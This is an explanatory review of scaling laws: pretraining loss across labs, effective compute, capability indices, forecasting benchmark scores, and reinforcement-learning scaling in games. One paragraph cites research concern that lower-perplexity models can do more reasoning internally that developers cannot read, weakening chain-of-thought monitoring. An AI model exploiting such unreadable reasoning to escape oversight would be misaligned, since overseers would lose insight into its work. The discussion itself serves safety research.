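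The levels of the two curves cannot be compared, because the companies tested their models on different text and used different tokenizers. Code is usually more predictable than prose, and some code is more predictable than other code. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If one tokenizer produces 30% more tokens than another from the same passage, two equally good models might have losses per token of 1.00 and 0.77.

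Measuring loss per byte of text, as Chai and Xiong did, removes most of this difference if everyone uses the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Until someone does, the slopes of the two curves are more informative than their levels, though the slopes also depend on the text.

### Effective compute and better methods

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. The plot uses release dates instead, so it shows a trend over time and not a scaling law. Between two releases, a company may have changed its compute, architecture, data and tokenizer, and it may have held a finished model back for months.

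Compute figures alone would still leave the floor unknown, which Pachocki lists among the difficulties with his proposal, according to Larsen and colleagues. With an exponent of 0.155, the value that the 2022 formula implies for compute, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.80 would take 3.6 times the compute if the floor is 0.3 and 17 times if it is 0.6. An outsider who knows only the two losses therefore can't tell whether the improvement needed a modest increase in compute or a very large one. The right exponent for OpenAI's code may also be quite different.

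Researchers account for better methods with the idea of *effective compute*, the amount of compute that an older reference method would have needed to reach the same loss. The compute law becomes

L = E + A / (G × C)^α

where C is the compute actually used and G is the efficiency gain over the reference method. If G is 10, a run does as well as one with ten times the compute would have done under the old method. Part of G may come from better data, which Patel and Han found to be worth more than better model recipes in their small experiments.

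Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast G has grown. They collected more than 200 results published from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text, then fitted a version of the joint law for size and data in which a given amount of either becomes more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of around 2 to 22 months. They found that growth in compute contributed more to better performance than improvements in methods did.

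Halving every eight months makes G grow 2.8-fold a year. If pretraining compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 11-fold. With the same exponent of 0.155, the excess loss above the floor falls by about 31% a year, compared with 19% from extra compute alone. But the range for G's annual growth, from less than 50% to 64-fold, is too wide for confident forecasts.

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took the earlier estimates to imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations from small models, they found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other studies that innovations they had not tested contributed less than another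 factor of 10.

Most of the missing gain came from the change from LSTMs to Transformers. The two architectures had different scaling exponents in the experiments, so the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Including that effect brings the total gain explained to 6,930-fold. Most of the other innovations tested showed little difference in exponent.

Even a small difference in exponents matters because it makes the efficiency gain grow with compute. Suppose excess loss falls as C^(−a) under an old method and as C^(−b) under a new one, with b larger than a. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). The efficiency gain G is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^(b/a − 1). With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, for example, G grows as C^0.2, so it becomes about four times as large when compute increases a thousandfold.

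A single figure for yearly progress in methods can therefore be misleading. New methods have improved small models much less than the largest ones, and the apparent gain depends on the method and scale used as the reference. Separating the contributions of methods and compute is also hard, because some methods help only when compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that research on methods might go much more slowly if training compute stopped increasing, but that METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic is evidence against this.

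### Capabilities over time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures performance on tests instead of loss. It combines results from 37 benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's other main comparison is with METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

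Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and scoring each on how well it predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the ECI, time horizons and a combined mathematics index. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

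The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI also warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Several other upward-bending curves predicted the results about as well as the two lines, so the data did not establish a precise growth rate.

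Time horizons can also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family could seem to accelerate as it crosses the easier range, even if its underlying rate of improvement stayed the same.

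The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, many of which come from only a few people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

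Capability scores for OpenAI's models have not tracked their loss. On the ECI, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, though the scores for the two older models are uncertain by several points. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even though the second gain in ECI was more than three times as large. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates to explain the second gain, since neither needs a better base model. Techkoll reports a similar observation by Kaplan that large-scale reinforcement learning raised the ECI scores of Anthropic's models a lot with almost no change in loss.

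The breaks also come at different times in different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up in ECI came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace only in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled only once, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's doubling came from the same reinforcement learning gains a year later, rather than from AI-assisted research. That would undercut METR's main explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic, but it cannot account for OpenAI's falling loss in 2026, because reinforcement learning comes after the base model is finished.

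OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but METR found no matching speedup in capabilities on either the ECI or its own capability index, according to Techkoll. Three METR researchers offer a possible explanation in a research note, which had less review than METR's reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely moves. OpenAI's models may have improved more through this skill before 2026 and more through lower loss since then.

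## From lower loss to higher benchmark scores

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems care mostly about what the systems can do. A scaling law for loss helps them only if an argument with two premises holds:

1. More training compute lowers the loss by a predictable amount.
2. A lower loss raises scores on tasks by a predictable amount.

If more training compute predictably lowers loss, and lower loss predictably raises benchmark scores, then more compute raises abilities by a predictable amount. The link between compute and loss is well supported, at least within one family of models, but the link between loss and scores is much weaker. Scores may change so irregularly as loss falls that a large model's score can't be predicted from those of small models. Scores may also depend on things the loss doesn't measure, so that two models with the same loss differ in ability.

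### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. A developer who had tested only the smaller versions would have had no reason to expect the rise, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

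Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵⁰. The loss per token on the correct answer is L = −ln p, so for an answer of n tokens the score is e^(−nL).

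| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% |

When accuracy per token rises by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, the score rises from almost nothing to 61%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, in which case it appears to have no ability.

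When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, based on how many tokens needed correcting, its scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

This is a good explanation of many jumps, and it gives forecasters a practical method, tracking a measure that moves before the headline score does. The jumps still matter, because the harsh score is often closer to what a user cares about. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues (2024) argue that some scores become predictable only after the loss has fallen below a certain threshold. If so, test models with losses above the threshold are of little use for predicting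 those scores, whatever the scoring rule.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests are among the harder benchmarks to forecast, even though the model only has to give the right option more probability than the others. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the incorrect options.

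A model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. To score a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probability of each option, rescale these to add up to one, and count the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, respectively. The loss on the right answer, which depends only on that answer's probability, has fallen by 0.69, a very large improvement. But the right answer's share between these two options has dropped from 67% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

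To measure how much this matters, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to include only the available options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

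The finding complicates the advice to use a scoring rule without a sharp threshold. The *Brier score* is one such rule, since it gives partial credit for probability placed on the right option. But it tracked compute little better than the rescaled probabilities did, because it is calculated from probabilities that already depend on the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to fit scaling laws for the incorrect options too.

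One family, INCITE, differed slightly from the others, and the researchers suspect that its training text contained some of the benchmark questions. A model that has seen the answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, which is another reason to be careful when comparing scores between developers.

### Forecasts of test scores

Some forecasts have nevertheless been very accurate. Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast its performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate for models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for one group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for four other groups were almost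 as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI also noted that the pass rate on an individual problem can fall as models grow, even when the average rises smoothly.

Most later forecasts first predict the loss, then predict accuracy from it. For Llama 3, Meta first fitted the relationship between training compute and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy, using both the small test runs and its older Llama 2 models, which had far more training. The test runs alone would have covered mainly the bottom of the sigmoid, so the good forecast for Llama 3 relied on already having large models.

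Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They forecast the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of small models that together used about 1% of the two models' compute. The forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. Tasks whose scores fluctuated more between runs were often harder to forecast.

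Lourie and colleagues got less encouraging results from a broader check in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores worsened, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

Gadre and colleagues (2024) found that the average error over dozens of benchmarks followed the loss closely, although the individual benchmarks were hard to predict. Irregular changes on different tasks partly cancel in the average. A forecast of the average helps decide whether a training run is worth its cost, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model will have a particular ability, such as writing working malware. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes his remark that nobody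 on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

### Fitting scores directly to compute

An alternative is to leave out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted accuracy to training compute with

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They chose this formula because it fitted the data, but it is also what the 50-token example would give if the loss per token on the answers fell as a power of compute with no floor.

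The formula also shows how a smooth law can produce an apparent jump. Suppose −ln Q halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Each increase then replaces the score with its square root, so a score of 1% rises to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. These scores trace an S-shaped curve, even though α is constant.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. The main forecasts used only models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The team fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The direct forecasts were more accurate than two-step forecasts from the same runs, which the team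 attributes to errors in the first step carrying over into the second.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, since OpenAI's coding forecast extrapolated about 150 times as far. The results also give little reason to prefer the formula, because a more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points and did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because such scores were too noisy to fit. That is reasonable, but it means this method, like OpenAI's, cannot forecast an ability that no small model has yet shown.

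A second formula separates model size from data:

−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

It resembles the joint law for loss but has no floor, since a model could in principle get every answer right. Some benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, so the team also gives a version with a maximum score below 100%. When they held out the largest runs and those with 160 tokens per parameter, the average error on the held-out runs was 1.8 points.

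Finished models are harder to forecast than base models, because developers do very different things with them after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the attainable score for a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the typical one. It collects results for many finished models, several of which may come from the same base model, and fits a curve near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute. To find the score that 95% of models don't exceed, for example, the fitting method gives errors for models above the curve 19 times the weight of errors for models below it.

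A curve like this can help someone estimate the compute budget for a target score. But it describes released models, and the true limit would be higher if few of them used a better training method. Training methods have changed quickly. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. That is under three times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model from 2024, which was far weaker. A law fitted to compute in 2024 would have badly underestimated the Claude models' scores.

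### Tasks that get worse with scale

On some tasks, larger models do worse even though their loss is lower. An early example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans published it in 2021 and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. This follows from the training objective, because human text contains misconceptions and a model that predicts it better will sometimes be better at repeating them.

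*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find more such tasks, which awarded prizes to eleven of them. In one, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. In the prompt's worked examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, but the test question is about a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. Larger models were more likely to pick up the misleading pattern and judge the bet by its result.

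Many of these declines did not last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times the compute of the largest models in the contest. As size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. GPT-4 also reversed the decline on hindsight neglect. One possible reason is that medium-sized models can detect the misleading pattern but can't yet detect that the question calls for something else. A falling score in small models therefore predicts the performance of large ones no better than a score stuck at zero does.

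### The same loss with different abilities

These problems all concern how to translate a loss into a score. A more basic problem is that base models with the same loss can become finished models with very different abilities. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so it cannot reflect what a model learns there.

His comparison of OpenAI's models makes the difference clear. Faisal reports the figures:

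| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch AI's method, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The method assumes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its ability, except where the benchmark is so hard that the model scores 0% or so easy that it scores 100%. On Epoch AI's own scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are a large difference.

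o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss still matters. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss about 0.03 lower, though it came out nine months later and probably benefited from other improvements. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks a given loss usually sets a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. That seems about right for models that get competent training after pretraining, but a base model with a very low loss is of little use as an assistant until a developer trains it to be one.

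A few pairs of models cannot show how large the effect is in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated it from 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the perplexity of each base model on text published after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

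ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

where ECI is the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation. The constant c is the yearly gain among models with equal perplexity, and it came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

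The result was almost the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice to publish losses on code alone. But the sample is small, with 19 models over 18 months, and using models from only one laboratory changed the estimate more than changing the text did, though it stayed within the margin of error. The 52% figure may also be somewhat too high. Newer models tend to have lower perplexity, so if measured perplexity is a noisy guide to the quality of pretraining, the equation will attribute some of the effect of that quality to the release date. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, which may gain more or less from training after pretraining.

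### With and without written reasoning

Loss is a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. When a test forbids this, the model must do the work inside the network as it answers, which is closer to what pretraining trains it to do. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how well the finished model does on tasks without written reasoning. draganover's concern is that models with lower perplexity can do more work that developers cannot read. The relationship may differ between architectures, however. draganover adds that design changes can raise this ability further, citing GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped model.

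This distinction matters for METR's research note of 5 December 2026, which suggests that skill in using extra output tokens explains why OpenAI's capability scores did not start rising faster when its loss started falling faster. According to Techkoll, METR would otherwise expect a break in both trends, because the loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. But the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index both let models use extra tokens freely, so they measure a combination of this skill and the quality of the base model.

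If gains from longer answers slowed in 2026 just as the loss began to fall faster, the combined score would have shown no break. This hypothesis is fairly flexible, because two factors that can each speed up or slow down could explain almost any pair of trends. One test is whether scores on tasks without written reasoning were nearly flat while OpenAI's loss was flat, then started to rise faster in early 2026.

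## Reinforcement learning in games and simulated environments

Pretraining suits scaling laws because the training text stays the same whatever the model does, and the loss usually falls smoothly as the model improves. Reinforcement learning (RL) has neither advantage. An RL agent is a model that produces its own training data by acting in an environment. A weak agent mostly sees the results of weak play, and its data changes as it improves. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces long stalls in learning to this feedback.

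Reward can also rise unevenly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, by Hilton, Tang and Schulman of OpenAI, gives the example of StarPilot, a video game in which an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20. The scoring rules therefore cause bends in the curve of average reward against compute.

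### Elo ratings

In two-player games, researchers can avoid the problem by rating agents on whom they beat. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating R such that the expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

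Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain that if Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, playing strength follows a power law in compute. If a player with Elo rating R has strength 10^(R/400), its expected score is its share of the two players' combined strength. When the rating rises by s points with each tenfold increase in compute C, strength grows as C^(s/400).

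The rating formula puts no upper limit on an agent's strength, but its win rate cannot exceed 100%. If ratings rise by 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute scores 95%, and one with a hundred times as much scores 99.7%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the same progress can therefore look endless when measured by rating and nearly complete when measured by win rate.

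Elo ratings are relative, so adding 100 points to every player's rating doesn't change the predicted results. They also work only if A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. This isn't true in games like rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings can't reliably predict who will win them.

### Hex and other board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. AlphaZero uses a tree search to look ahead, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. The network is trained to imitate the search's choices and predict the winner. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. An existing program could play perfectly at these sizes, so it served as a fixed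 reference point for the models' ratings.

On every board, the best rating available at each level of compute at first stayed flat near random play, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute before levelling off at perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted the larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. This scaling law is unusual because it also covers the difficulty of the task, which most scaling laws hold fixed.

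Jones describes the slope as meaning that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. That is exactly the win rate in a toy model where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. But a two-thirds win rate corresponds to 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the measured slope is steeper. To check whether the assumption about A, B and C had distorted the ratings, Jones also rated every agent by its games against a single strong opponent. The relationship was still a straight line, but the slope rose to 600, so the slope is less certain than the linear form.

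Neumann and Gros repeated the exercise with two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, training each network six times from different random starting points.

| | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength grows with parameters as | N^0.88 | N^0.87 |
| Strength grows with compute as | C^0.55 | C^0.55 |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.62 | C^0.63 |

The two games are quite different, but in both the line bent only near perfect play. A compute exponent of 0.55, however, means only 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the slope in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggest it may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while they varied only width. The form of the law therefore has independent support, but a developer can't assume that the exponent from one game will hold in another.

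### Exchanging training for search

An AlphaZero agent also uses compute during play, and more compute lets it search a larger tree and look further ahead. Jones tested agents on the 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions and found that each tenfold increase in training compute gave the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, an agent that searched 150 positions per move could keep its rating while searching only 10 if it had ten times the training compute.

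Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. He explains the near-even rate by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. As with the choice of a language model's size, the best split between training and search compute depends on how heavily the agent will be used. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a similar rate for language models, based on five techniques including tree search. Using 10 to 100 times the compute per answer can replace roughly a factor of ten in training compute.

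The exchange has limits. In Hex, each agent's rating levelled off as its search tree grew. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested a chess network with 6.3 million parameters over a much wider range and rated it against the program Stockfish.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
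| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The two largest searches explored several branches at once, which saves time but can make the search less effective, so the table may slightly understate the gains from search. Even so, the returns clearly diminish. Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth of the parameters on the positions from the larger network's training. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached 2,873, about the same as the larger network with 1,000, so it needed roughly a hundred times as many searches to make up for its weaker evaluation of positions.

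### Intrinsic performance

Many environments have only one player, so agents can't be rated by their results against opponents. Hilton and colleagues replaced reward with *intrinsic performance*, the least compute that any model in a family needs to match an agent's average reward. If it takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOPs to average 15 points in StarPilot, then every agent that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOPs, however it was trained.

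This removes the bends caused by the scoring rules. Intrinsic performance, I, then followed a law much like the 2020 formula for language models:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^a + (T_c / T)^b

where T is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment, and the other letters are fitted constants. The law held for three video games with computer-generated levels, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and an artificial task based on recognizing handwritten digits. It fitted only after the team left out the start of training.

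The best model size grew as compute to a power between 0.40 and 0.65 in the video games, about 0.76 in Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 in the digit task. These exponents are uncertain because Hilton and colleagues, like Kaplan and colleagues with language models, read results at different points of the same long runs instead of training separately for each compute budget. They suggest that careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but consider their evidence inconclusive.

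The constants differed between tasks far more than the exponents did. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task. One likely reason is the delay between an action and its reward, which makes it harder to tell which action earned the reward. When the team lengthened the period over which the model had to assign credit in the digit task, the number of steps needed rose roughly linearly.

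Intrinsic performance cannot forecast a score, because it is measured in compute. Doubling the compute of the best possible run doubles its intrinsic performance by definition, regardless of how the reward changes. Converting intrinsic performance into a score requires a curve of reward against compute, which extends only to the highest reward measured so far. Within that range, the law can still predict how quickly an untested model would learn. It implies that an infinitely wide network would match the largest StarPilot model's final score in about half the steps.

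Some environments have a measure that scales smoothly. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo scaled smoothly except at the highest skill levels, where it fell below the trend.

### Forecasts for StarPilot and Craftax

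Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted Elo ratings to single-player environments. They set aside 1,024 versions of each environment and ran every agent on all of them. Each version counted as a game between every pair of agents, and the agent with the higher reward won. The size of the difference didn't matter, so an uneven reward scale did little harm. An agent that acted at random had a rating of zero.

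They tested this in StarPilot and in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat in which the agent descends through a series of levels. They first fitted power laws for the best batch size and learning rate. Then they trained models of various sizes at five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, with ten runs per configuration, and used equal-compute curves to find the best size and rating at each budget. They measured model size in FLOPs per frame, where a frame is what the agent observes at one step.

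| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size grows as | C^0.44 | C^0.43 |
| Rating gained per tenfold compute | 241 | 224 |
| Error in best size at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 31% too large | 3% too large |
| Rating at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, predicted | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Rating at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, best found | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Rating at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, predicted | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Rating at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, achieved | 1,312 | 2,186 |

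The forecasts were good at ten times the largest budget used for the fit. The forecast model size for StarPilot was off by 31%, but this lowered the rating by only 8 points. Average reward was much less useful for forecasting, because its curve extrapolated poorly in StarPilot and did not fit even the original data in Craftax.

At a hundred times the budget, both forecasts were about 80 points too high. According to the fitted slopes, each run's score should have taken less than half the compute. From 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, models of the recommended size gained 210 points in StarPilot, fairly close to the fitted gain of 241, but only 123 in Craftax, where the fitted gain was 224. The Craftax curve may be starting to flatten. The recommended size may also have been wrong at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but the team could not check this because they trained only one size per game at that budget.

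The largest Craftax run scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. This is a large practical success for a simple algorithm, but the run used 135 billion frames, while the earlier one used 4 billion. The result shows that much more training improves scores in Craftax, but it provides little evidence about how accurate the law is. The rating forecast could not have predicted the 54.0% score, because an Elo rating describes an agent's rank among other agents, not how much of the game it completes.

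Zheng and colleagues used only one algorithm, A2C, which trains a network to choose actions and to estimate future reward. There is some evidence for algorithms that choose actions by estimating the future reward from each one. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports successful extrapolations for three of them on simulated control tasks. Developers could save data by making more training updates per step, at a predictable cost in compute. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds model size, giving the data needed to reach a chosen level of performance as

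D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

where σ is the number of updates per step and D_min is the least data that could ever be enough. Fixing the level of performance avoids the problem of uneven reward, but the constants have to be fitted again for each level.

### When a larger model does worse

The trend in Craftax is smooth overall but includes a reversal at small compute budgets. Of two models that Zheng and colleagues compared, the larger did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. They therefore left the 10¹⁴ results out of their fits for batch size and learning rate.

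They suspect a quirk of the game is the cause. On most levels the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first level the way into the dungeon is always open. Fighting is easier to learn than finding the entrance, so agents learn to fight first. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs they learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stop fighting. Because one skill replaces another, the agent doesn't need a larger network, and a smaller one can train on more frames for the same compute. Records of which tasks the agents completed fit this account.

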